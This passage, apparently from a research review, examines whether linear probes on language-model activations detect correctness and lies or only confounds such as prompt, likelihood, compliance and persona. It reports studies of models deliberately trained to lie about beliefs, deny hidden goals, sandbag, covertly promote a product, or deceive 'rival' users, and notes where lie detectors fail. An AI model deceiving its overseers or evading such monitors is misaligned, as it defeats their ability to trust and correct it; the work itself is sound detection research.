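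A limit on answer length can distort labels too. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studied a 2.6-billion-parameter looped model, which runs the same layers several times for each token. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of its answers to GSM8K mathematics problems were marked correct. When the limit was raised to 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that could be parsed were correct. Many of the answers originally marked wrong had been cut off by the limit, so a probe could predict the labels by recognising problems that need long solutions.

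### A verification task with exact labels

To avoid these problems, Villuri and colleagues built a task in which the model only has to answer YES or NO. The prompt lists premises and a candidate conclusion and asks whether the conclusion follows. The task uses 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 subject areas, for a total of 600 sets of premises. Each set appears once with its valid conclusion and once with a version made invalid by a single edit, such as adding "not".

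The labels are exact, and the answers are single words, so none can be fragments. Each probe was tested on a logical structure absent from its training data, and its layer was chosen using only the training structures. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, output YES all 1,200 times.

| Information used (Qwen3-0.6B) | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's answer | 0.500 |
| Embedding of the text from a separate encoder | 0.642 |
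| Word overlap between conclusion and premises | 0.759 |
| Logit margin between YES and NO | 0.887 |
| Probe on the activations | 0.964 |

The logit margin is the score the model gives YES minus the score it gives NO. It equals

m = u·h

where h is the activation after the last layer and u is the difference between the output weights for the two words. If the model must choose between them, it answers YES whenever m is above 0. The margin needs no training and no access to earlier layers, yet it ranks valid conclusions above invalid ones 88.7% of the time.

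The model's answers lose this information because every margin is positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The ranking is good but the cutoff is in the wrong place, as with some probes trained on imbalanced data.

### Moving the cutoff

Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold, τ, on 29 of the 30 structures and answered YES on the remaining one only if m was above τ. With τ at about 2.93, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%.

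No other cutoff could give much higher accuracy. The average margins for valid and invalid conclusions are 1.72 standard deviations apart. If both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, the AUROC should be Φ(1.72/√2) = 0.89 and the best possible accuracy Φ(1.72/2) = 81%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both predictions match the measured values.

Setting the cutoff at the median margin also gave 81% accuracy, without any labels. This works because exactly half of the conclusions are valid, a proportion that would rarely be known in practice. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. Accuracy rose to 81.4% and the average margin fell to 0.01 standard deviations above zero, while the margin's AUROC hardly changed, from 0.880 to 0.893.

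Across 90 model-prompt combinations covering five models, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The exception was prompts that replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters. In one of these, the margin of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 had an AUROC of 0.03, meaning its ranking was almost completely reversed and no choice of cutoff could correct it.

The probe's advantage over the margin shrank with model size, from 0.076 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.010 at 4 billion and 0.008 at 8 billion. Villuri and colleagues call the remaining advantage "real but thin". That description understates the result for the smallest model, where the probe was 89.8% accurate and the corrected margin 81%, a difference that cut errors by nearly half. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe made about 60 errors, compared with 82 in the model's own answers. It corrected about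 52 of those 82 but made about 30 errors on questions the model had answered correctly.

Their account also applies less directly to earlier studies than they suggest. A misplaced cutoff can explain why a model's answers are worse than a probe's, but AUROC and K depend only on ranking. On WinoBias, Orgad and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.45 for Mistral's P(True) and 0.92 for the probe. Wording the question to the model better might close that gap, but moving a cutoff cannot.

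### Plausible conclusions without their premises

A probe can do well on the verification task without detecting whether the conclusion follows from the premises, because an invalid conclusion may sound wrong on its own. Villuri and colleagues tested this by removing the premises or replacing them with premises from a different problem. The probe's AUROC was 0.817 with the conclusion alone, 0.828 with the replaced premises, and 0.962 with the matching premises. The baseline for verifying logic is therefore about 0.82 rather than the chance level of 0.5.

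Most of the edits reversed a statement's polarity, which often makes it implausible. On negated conclusions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.933 without premises. When the edit only swapped the roles of two things, the AUROC was 0.592 without premises and 0.915 with them. This is good evidence that the model does more than judge plausibility, though it comes from only 46 sentences. The logit margin may also benefit from plausibility, but it has no reported control of this kind.

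A second task removed plausibility as a cue. An ant starts at the origin and follows a list of moves, and the model must classify a stated final position as correct or incorrect. The incorrect positions are correct answers to other problems, so the position alone doesn't indicate whether it is correct, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.5.

| Task (Qwen3-0.6B) | Logit margin | Probe |
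|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Ant, two or three moves | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Ant, four to six moves | 0.538 | 0.581 |

On the short paths, the margin accounts for less than half of the probe's advantage over chance, compared with more than 80% on the logic task. Whether most hidden knowledge is already in the output scores therefore depends on the task, at least for this model. Both tasks are synthetic and in English, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to larger models or ordinary questions.

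### Question difficulty and the training cutoff

Questions about events after a model's training cutoff create another confound. If a dataset mixes them with familiar older facts, a probe can predict correctness by detecting which questions are recent. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, added a third group of questions about obscure facts from before the cutoff. Models often get these wrong, although the answers were probably in their training data.

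The resulting benchmark, ConfabQA, has 784 questions. Qwen3-1.7B answered 47.3% of the older questions correctly and 19.5% of the recent ones. A classifier that used only whether a question was older or recent would therefore predict correctness with an AUROC of about 0.66.

Kazei probed the last token of the prompt, before the answer began, and compared the result with the best of four baselines. One used the words of the question and another used numerical features of the text. The third added the subject area, and the fourth also added the question's category, which reflects its expected difficulty.

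| What the probe predicts (Qwen3-1.7B) | Accuracy relative to best baseline (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Whether the question is about events after the cutoff | +3.0 |
| Correctness, all questions | +2.4 |
| Correctness, older questions only | +3.0 |
| Correctness, obscure questions only | −2.5 |
| Refusal rather than a wrong answer | +7.4 |

The three differences for correctness are within the variation between test folds. Choosing the best of 29 layers also gives the probe a small advantage by chance. Simple text features already detected questions about recent events with at least 94% accuracy, because nearly all of these questions mention a year.

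The result does not hold for every model. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the probe beat the text baselines by 24.9 points on Llama 3.2 3B but only 4.4 on Qwen3-1.7B. Llama's probe also kept about 81% of its advantage over the majority-class baseline when Kazei applied it to other datasets without refitting. Some models seem to represent more about their chances of answering correctly than simple features of the question reveal.

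Comparing two answers to the same question controls for difficulty more completely than any list of features. Kirin applied a probe to the first 48 tokens of the looped model's reasoning on logic problems, excluding answers that had already stated a conclusion by that point. The probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the generated tokens. On a second set of 1,164 questions, combining those probabilities with simple facts about the question worked about as well as the probe.

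Question difficulty still cannot fully explain the probe's results. In 73 held-out pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer by the model to the same question, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time. But a language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so much of the information was visible in the text. The within-question result was also inconclusive on GSM8K and on another version of the model.

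### Predicting whether code will work

The best evidence against a simple text explanation comes from programming. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 444 problems from LiveCodeBench and labeled its programs by running unit tests rather than by word overlap. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted whether the first attempt would pass.

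| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the activations | 0.881 |
| Probe after removing prompt length | 0.842 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |

To control for prompt length, Di Cicco used linear regression to predict each number in the activation from the length, then subtracted the prediction. This leaves any nonlinear effect of length in place. However, three nonlinear classifiers given only the length scored no higher than 0.657, so length cannot explain most of the result.

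The study's only baseline was prompt length. It did not include a classifier trained on the problem text, a comparison with the model's output probabilities or a control for difficulty, although the problems come in easy, medium and hard tiers. If the tiers were equally common and the model solved 80% of easy problems, 35% of medium ones and 5% of hard ones, it would solve 40% overall, as it did in the experiment, and a classifier that knew only the tier would have an AUROC of 0.85. The actual pass rates by tier may be quite different, but without them we can't rule out that the probe's AUROC of 0.842 mostly reflects difficulty.

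The experiment also limited each program to 1,024 tokens. If the model ran out of space on problems that need long programs, a probe could predict some failures from the expected length of the solution, as on GSM8K. Comparing several attempts at the same problem would control for both difficulty and expected length. This comparison would require a probe on the activations over the generated code, because a probe on the prompt alone would give every attempt the same score.

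### Correctness and the model's own judgement

Even when an experiment controls for difficulty and wording, a correctness probe may detect whether the model would endorse its answer, which usually matches whether the answer is correct. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) treats the correctness of a program and the correctness of the model's verdict on it as separate targets. For the second, it trains a probe only on programs where the model's verdict was right. The verdict and the truth always match on those programs, so the data cannot be used to tell which one the probe has learned.

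Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested probes on answers whose correctness differed from the model's own judgement of them. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors, with eight attempts per question. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu kept one of each and asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. The probes read the last token of the answer, before this follow-up question. Lu discarded a question if the model was uncertain about either answer, meaning that its probability of "Yes" was between 0.3 and 0.7.

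A simplified model shows what to expect. Write each activation as

φ = o·c + s·j

where o is +1 for right and −1 for wrong answers, s is +1 for answers the model endorses and −1 for those it rejects, and c and j are the directions for correctness and judgement. If the two always agree in training, the difference of means points along c + j. By the same arithmetic as for the general and reversing directions of Bürger and colleagues, this probe follows the model's judgement on conflicts whenever j is longer than c.

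Lu trained a difference-of-means probe on all the retained answers from one subject, using only correctness labels, and tested it on answers from the other subject where correctness and endorsement conflicted. The probe ranked wrong but endorsed answers above right but rejected ones in all eight combinations of model and transfer direction, with an AUROC between 0.567 and 0.874. Each question supplied one right and one wrong answer, so question difficulty cannot have shaped the probe.

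Lu then estimated separate directions for correctness and judgement by averaging over the other property. Across subjects, the judgement direction predicted judgement with an AUROC of 0.572 to 0.928, while the correctness direction predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.167 to 0.441, which is below chance. The difference persisted after Lu controlled for answer length and text likelihood.

A probe can score below chance even if the model does not represent truth backwards. In the simplified model, the correctness direction ranks conflicts in reverse if c·j is larger than |c|², which happens when c points partly along j and j is long enough. Another direction could still separate right from wrong answers by cancelling j. Logistic regression trained on enough conflicts might find such a direction, but Lu tested only differences between averages. Because the answers were selected, they do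 not show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use.

A probe that follows the model's judgement reveals little more than asking the model, which is what P(True) does. Gekhman and colleagues found that their probe ranked answers better than P(True) in all 12 combinations of model and question type, so it was not just reproducing that judgement. Their comparison included answers about which the model was unsure, whereas Lu excluded them. The probe's advantage may come mainly from these answers. Calculating K, the ranking measure, separately for confident and uncertain judgements could test this.

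## Lie detectors that track instructions, likelihood or persona

Role-play is another case where what a model endorses can conflict with what is correct. A model playing a flat-earther denies facts that it confirms as an ordinary assistant. A lie detector is a probe meant to flag statements the model believes are false, so anyone testing one on role-play has to decide whether to treat the assistant's beliefs or the character's as the model's own. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* applies eight earlier probes to such cases and traces many of their failures to confounds in their training data.

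### Fifteen characters who deny established facts

The study's dataset contains 1,486 yes/no questions. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered every question twice, each time in a short sentence, giving 8,916 responses. For one answer, the system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." For the other, it assigned one of 15 characters, such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." Five characters are modern types such as astrologers, five come from fictional worlds such as Harry Potter and *1984*, and five hold outdated scientific beliefs. The prompts describe the character without telling the model what to answer. The researchers kept a question only if all three models answered it correctly as the assistant and wrongly as the character.

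They define a lie relative to the default assistant's belief, meaning the answer the assistant gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They checked for consistency by sampling five answers to each question. When the model plays a flat-earther, its claim that the Earth is flat therefore counts as a lie, even though it agrees with the character's belief. They chose this definition because users see the same false content whatever the model's reason for producing it.

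The definition of a lie is open to dispute. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) count a statement as a lie only if the model believes the opposite in the context where it makes the statement. They warn that role-play prompts may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case its answer would not be a lie.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* suggests that role-play usually changes internal representations of truth only slightly. The researchers used probes to score claims that people of a past era would have believed, on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers raised these scores by only 0.05, although the model then identified itself as the character 98% of the time. The probes could detect larger shifts, since training that made the model broadly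 misaligned raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. However, the researchers put the claims in the user's message, so their result does not show how a probe scores falsehoods that the model generates in character.

### Both answers under the same prompt

In the original version of the persona dataset, every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a character prompt, so a classifier that recognised only the system prompt would have an AUROC of 1. Likelihood is a second cue, because the true answer is more probable than the false one in 83% of pairs.

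To remove the first cue, the researchers put the assistant's true answer into the conversation with the character. A conversation with the conspiracy theorist about the 1969 Moon landing then ends with either the character's claim that the government filmed it on a Hollywood set or the assistant's statement that the landing was real. Both versions have the same system prompt and question, so a probe can only use the answer and how it relates to the prompt and question.

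The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B. It has nine rows because the probe for true and false statements appears in two versions.

| What the probe learned to separate | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the character prompt | Both under the assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.766 |
| True and false statements, in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.976 |
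| Honest and dishonest instructions, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions, principal component | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.602 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.893 |
| Honest and false answers, read after "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 |
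| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.881 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.090 |

Under the shared character prompt, the AUROC of the logistic-regression probe for instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and that of Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328. Losing the system-prompt cue could explain a fall to 0.5, but not below it. At least two other cues are now reversed, because the true answer is less likely than the false one and violates the instruction to play the character.

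The scores of two probes barely changed: the chat version of the true/false probe (0.899 to 0.885) and the probe for replies that repeat or contradict the prompt (0.906 to 0.901). This is probably because the system prompt doesn't predict the label in either probe's training data.

Showing the probe an answer that the model didn't write in that conversation doesn't explain most of the drops. The researchers checked this by placing both answers under the assistant prompt, where seven of the nine probes did better than under the character prompt and the "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.991. These high scores don't show that the probes detect truth, because the true answer is also the more likely and more compliant one under the assistant prompt.

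### Setting truth against likelihood, belief and compliance

The researchers then built three tests in which truth is negatively correlated with one suspected confound.

- **Likelihood.** In a 17-round game, false answers earn points, and the earlier rounds contain mostly false answers. The last question asks whether 11 is a prime number. "Yes" is true, but the model finds "No" far more likely.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The two answers are 42 and 13.
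- **Instruction compliance.** The model must give a number in square brackets. To the question "What is 7+6?", the true answer "(13)" breaks the rule and the false answer "[11]" follows it. In other examples the rule requires parentheses, so the type of bracket alone does not reveal the label.

The table gives AUROCs for the same probes on Llama.

| What the probe learned to separate | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
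|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements, in a chat | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions, logistic regression | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions, principal component | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Honest and false answers, read after "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
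| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

A low score on the likelihood test is more informative than a high one, because each question comes with a line, such as "Factual assessment: Yes", that gives the right answer. A probe could score 1.000 by checking whether the reply matches this line, just as a probe in the Alice experiments could check whether two sentiment words match.

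On compliance, all the earlier probes scored below chance except the one built from "Are you being deceptive?", which scored 0.956. Its developers had reversed its direction because that worked better on their own data. Without the reversal, it would score 0.044 on compliance and 0.804, 0.345 and 0.910 in the previous table, much like the other probes. Its high compliance score is therefore no evidence of robustness.

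The result is less uniform on other models. On Gemma 3, two of the nine probes scored above 0.5 on compliance, and on Gemma 4 five did, though two of them only barely.

The researchers suggest that confounds such as compliance help explain the failures under the shared character prompt. The Llama scores give this only limited support. The probe with the worst compliance score (0.032) had the best score under the character prompt (0.901). Across all nine probes, the rank correlation between the two scores is −0.18, so failing the bracket test does not predict failing on role-play. Breaking a formatting rule may affect the activations differently from breaking character.

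### Training on answers that disobey an instruction

A stronger test of the explanation is to change the training data and see whether the failures disappear. The researchers had trained the chat version of the true/false probe on affirmative and negated statements. To this training data they added questions about chemical symbols, with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, the system prompt is "No matter the question, always answer with No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled deceptive.

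In these examples, the false answer is always the one that follows the instructions, and the model gives it more than 99% of the probability it assigns to the two answers. A probe that relied on compliance or likelihood would misclassify them. Using these examples applies the same remedy as training on both affirmative and negated statements, but to a different confound.

The next table compares successive versions of the probe. The end-of-turn token is a marker that closes the assistant's message.

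| Version of the probe | Llama, character prompt | Llama, compliance | Gemma 4, character prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements, last token of the statement | 0.607 | 0.070 | 0.626 |
| Plain statements, end-of-turn token | 0.898 | 0.164 | – |
| Statements in a chat, end-of-turn token | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.215 |
| The same with disobedient answers added | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.988 |

On Llama, most of the improvement under the character prompt comes from changing the token position. The disobedient answers matter much more on Gemma 4, where the score rises from 0.215 to 0.988. This is the best evidence that compliance or likelihood caused some of the failures. The new topic of chemical symbols probably doesn't explain the improvement, because a version limited to cities and translations did equally well on Llama, scoring 0.975.

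The new probe also scored 1.000 on all three confounder tests on Llama. The researchers acknowledge that this is unsurprising, because they designed its training data to separate truth from these confounds. Its score of 0.976 under the character prompt is more informative, since the training data contain no flat-earthers or wizards, but that test still sets truth against an instruction, much as the training data do. The probe was weaker on fictional characters. On Gemma 3, its AUROC for the Harry Potter wizard was only 0.693, possibly because facts about well-documented fictional worlds are entangled with facts about the real one.

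A probe can pass all three tests and still fail on role-play. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on each test and 1.000 when each answer followed its own prompt, but only 0.171 under the shared character prompt. The researchers conclude that other confounds probably remain to be found. For example, the probe may reflect how the character would answer the follow-up question. A conspiracy theorist who has just said that the Moon landing was real would presumably admit to lying. The Nora test might miss this because its prompt explicitly allows her to give an answer she doesn't believe.

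### Clues in the prompt and the written reasoning

A probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions may detect only the instruction. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested this on Gemma 3 models. The models still answered correctly in 29% to 41% of the examples with a deceptive instruction. Kumar compared how well the probes detected these failed lies with how well they detected the successful ones.

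| Model | AUROC, successful lies | AUROC, correct answers despite the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

A detector of false statements should not flag correct answers. Kumar notes that the probe might be detecting an intention to deceive, or simply the prompt. In a control experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes could tell the two kinds of instruction apart even from replies that stated no answer.

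A model's written reasoning can also reveal the behaviour being probed. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tested probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Removing tokens that contained evidence of the behaviour, such as system prompts or reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 percentage points. The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it.

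| Behaviour | AUROC with textual evidence | AUROC when the model does not verbalise the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |

The comparison suggests that much of the original performance came from information a reader could also see. But the models in the last column had undergone extra training, and they might have learned to give poor answers without representing them as deliberate. In that case, there would be no hidden intention for a probe to detect.

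### Models trained to lie about a verified belief

Cooney and colleagues point out that a model fine-tuned to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. In seven existing families of models trained for hidden behaviours, they found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Lie-detection results on such models, good or poor, are therefore hard to interpret.

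Cooney and colleagues trained 13 new models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Some treat the user as a woman, for example, but deny knowing the user's gender. The models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the team discarded responses where the reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. Because the models had learned this reasoning in training, it might not reflect what they compute. To check further, the team gave them new tasks that use the belief indirectly, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. Models based on the older Qwen version used the trained gender in 60% of cases, and those based on the newer version did so in 78%.

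The next table compares these models with the original Qwen models when prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so chance is 0.5. The third detector classifies the output probabilities of the answers to 50 unrelated yes/no questions asked after the statement, and uses no activations.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
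|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes rank the trained models' lies equally well, but the instruction probe's balanced accuracy is close to chance. Cooney and colleagues set each probe's cutoff so that it flagged 1% of ordinary responses, and the instruction probe's cutoff does not carry over to the new setting.

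To test whether fine-tuning caused the decline, Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt to induce the gender secret in an ordinary Qwen model. The "Did you lie?" probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its decline on the trained models. The instruction probe scored only 0.50, so it fails on this kind of secret whether the secret is induced by prompting or by fine-tuning.

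A separate language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues attribute this partly to keeping only responses with a visible sign of the belief. Such selection is hard to avoid, because proving that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection.

They also tested prompted lies on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. It is unknown whether this also holds for trained lies. Errors in setting a detector's cutoff can also affect published results. When Cooney and colleagues replicated the instruction probe, they found that the original code had set the cutoff from individual tokens instead of whole responses. Correcting this lowered the share of lies the probe caught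 on a role-play dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

### More varied training data

Newer probes do considerably better on most of the same trained models. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 conversations, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples and controls for length. Most of the falsehoods contradict something stated earlier in the conversation. Their most flexible probe is a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens. After the model's response, they add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" They then subtract the probe's score for one of two possible replies from its score for the other, to cancel any effect of their shared context.

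They tested the probe on eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The probe had to distinguish denials of a model's real goal from denials of goals it did not have. Its AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models, and 0.63 on a model that underperforms on mathematics questions in English.

These scores, except the one for the mathematics model, are above the 0.75 that Cooney and colleagues found for their two probes, but they do not show that a probe is necessary. The model's own output probabilities for the two replies to the follow-up question had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the probe. As with the logit margin on logic problems, much of the hidden information was available in the output probabilities. The test may also be confounded because each model had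 received training about its real goal, so a probe might detect a familiar topic instead of a lie.

The eighth model gives some evidence against this. It secretly promotes a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers but behaves normally towards free users. When the model denied this goal to enterprise customers, the probe caught 94% of the lies at a 2% false-positive rate. The probe flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users, so the topic alone did not trigger it. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model has a separate persona for free users, which in some sense does not believe it has the goal. If so, testing a model in one persona could miss a goal that it pursues in another.

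They offer a similar explanation for the failure on the mathematics model, arguing that it may not believe it has the hidden goal when asked about it out of context. When they added an example of the behaviour to the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. This supports their explanation, but the example also adds visible evidence against the model's denial, and the probe was trained to detect falsehoods that visible evidence contradicts.

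## Probes fitted only where the truth is also the expected answer

If a model has learned to deceive and has not been caught, researchers have no examples of its lies on which to train a lie detector. They could still fit a truth probe on questions where they trust the model to answer correctly. But on those questions the true answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so the labels do not distinguish the two. When the model starts to deceive, the probe could track either the truth or the model's upcoming answer.

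### Models trained to make errors for "Bob"

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors if it contained "Bob". They trained one model for each pairing of eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and 12 sets of two-choice questions. The errors follow their own rules rather than reversing every correct answer. With "Bob" in the prompt, for example, a model is trained to say that a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

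The researchers trained probes on Alice prompts and tested them unchanged on Bob prompts. They point out that the training data are ambiguous, because a probe that fits them could represent either the correct answer or "what the model will output". Only the Bob prompts can separate the two. To measure the result, they calculated how much of the gap between the erroneous and the correct answers a probe recovered:

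share recovered = (A − A_floor) / (A_ceiling − A_floor)

Here A is the probe's AUROC for the correct answer on Bob prompts. The floor, which averaged 0.53, is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict the erroneous answers on those prompts. The ceiling, which averaged 0.89, is the AUROC of a probe trained and tested on Alice prompts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between them, for an AUROC of about 0.85. When trained only on the easiest quarter of the Alice questions and tested on the hardest quarter of the Bob questions, it recovered 75%, for an AUROC of 0.79.

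These figures depend on the layer. Probes in the middle layers usually gave the correct answer, but those in later layers sometimes matched the model's wrong output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe's advantage over chance on its training distribution was at least 95% of the maximum. This rule needs no labels from Bob prompts, but they proposed it partly because they had seen the middle layers do better in the same experiments, so the results may slightly overstate how well the probes work.

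The correct answer was still recoverable despite the late-layer failures, since a probe trained with correct labels on Bob prompts recovered 98.4% of the gap. Probes trained on the erroneous labels also failed to switch to the model's output when tested on Alice prompts, so fine-tuning seems to have left both sets of answers readable under either name. The persistence of the correct answer therefore doesn't show that the models treated truth specially. The researchers doubt that this extends to every character a model can imitate, since a model could hardly represent what each of them believes at all times.

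CCS and the top principal component rarely followed the erroneous output, but they recovered only 66% of the gap. CCS was also sensitive to prompt wording. On Mistral-7B, replacing a single prompt template with a varied mixture lowered the share of the gap that CCS recovered in the easy-to-hard test from 67% to −1%. The share for logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%.

An alternative is to look for unusual activations instead of false answers. Mallen and colleagues collected the probe outputs from all layers and measured how far each example lay from the typical easy Alice example. This distance separated hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions with an AUROC of 0.95. Some of that separation may come from the name itself, because the AUROC was still 0.79 to 0.88 on the three datasets where the erroneous answers were about as accurate as the correct ones.

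### A secret bit, an ally and a rival

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu reduced the ambiguity to a single bit. The system prompt gives the bit's value, for instance by stating that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks what the bit is. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Each prompt gives a new code for the answer, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so no letter always stands for the same answer.

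| | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | K | L |

Some models learned the game through reinforcement learning that rewarded them for deceiving rivals, while others were only instructed to deceive them. The probes are logistic regressions on the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers.

### Why the two AUROCs add up to one

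Let t be the true bit and a the prescribed answer. On ally trials, t = a. A truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe fitted on these trials receive the same activations and labels, so they are the same probe, with the same score s.

On rival trials, a = 1 − t. If s ranks a pair of trials correctly for truth, it therefore ranks the same pair wrongly for the prescribed answer, and vice versa. With ties counted as half, this gives

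AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

Suppose the probe scores two rival trials with a true bit of 1 at 0.2 and 0.6, and two with a true bit of 0 at 0.5 and 0.9. The trial with a true bit of 1 scores higher in only one of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

The identity follows from the labels, whatever the model does. It requires the prescribed answer to be the opposite of the truth on every rival trial, so it would not hold exactly for the "Bob" models, whose errors sometimes match the right answer.

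A truth AUROC near 0 could therefore be reported either as a truth probe that failed, which might suggest that the model had hidden or lost the truth, or as a prescribed-answer probe that worked. Held-out ally trials cannot distinguish between these descriptions. A nearly perfect reversed ranking means that the activations still contain information about the bit.

### Fitting on both roles

Adding rival trials labelled with the true bit makes the truth differ from the prescribed answer in about half of the training data. This is the same remedy as training on both affirmative and negated statements, except that the user's role varies instead of the polarity. The table compares probes fitted with and without rival trials by their AUROC for truth on held-out rival trials, at the final layer.

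| Model and source of the deception | False answers to rivals | Fitted on ally trials | Fitted on both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, constant answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
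| Mistral-7B, rewarded, constant answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The first row averages three training runs, in which the ally-fitted probe scored between 0.000 and 0.010. So the true bit was still linearly decodable from a model that lied to rivals every time.

The probe fitted on both roles also had more data, with 700 examples against about 350 for the ally-fitted probe. Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from separating the labels. However, a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the low scores, since it would pull the AUROC towards 0.5, not 0. The ally-fitted probe also reached an AUROC of 1.000 in earlier layers of the same Gemma model with the same number of examples. In one run, its AUROC dropped to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27.

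The probe fitted on both roles does not appear to be the ally-fitted probe with its sign reversed, though a reversed probe would also rank rival trials correctly. A reversed probe would get the ally half of the training data for both roles wrong, and its direction would have a cosine similarity of −1 to the ally-fitted direction. In four rewarded models, the final-layer similarity was between 0.53 and 0.59. The simplest check would be the probe's AUROC on held-out ally trials, which Jayabahu did not keep.

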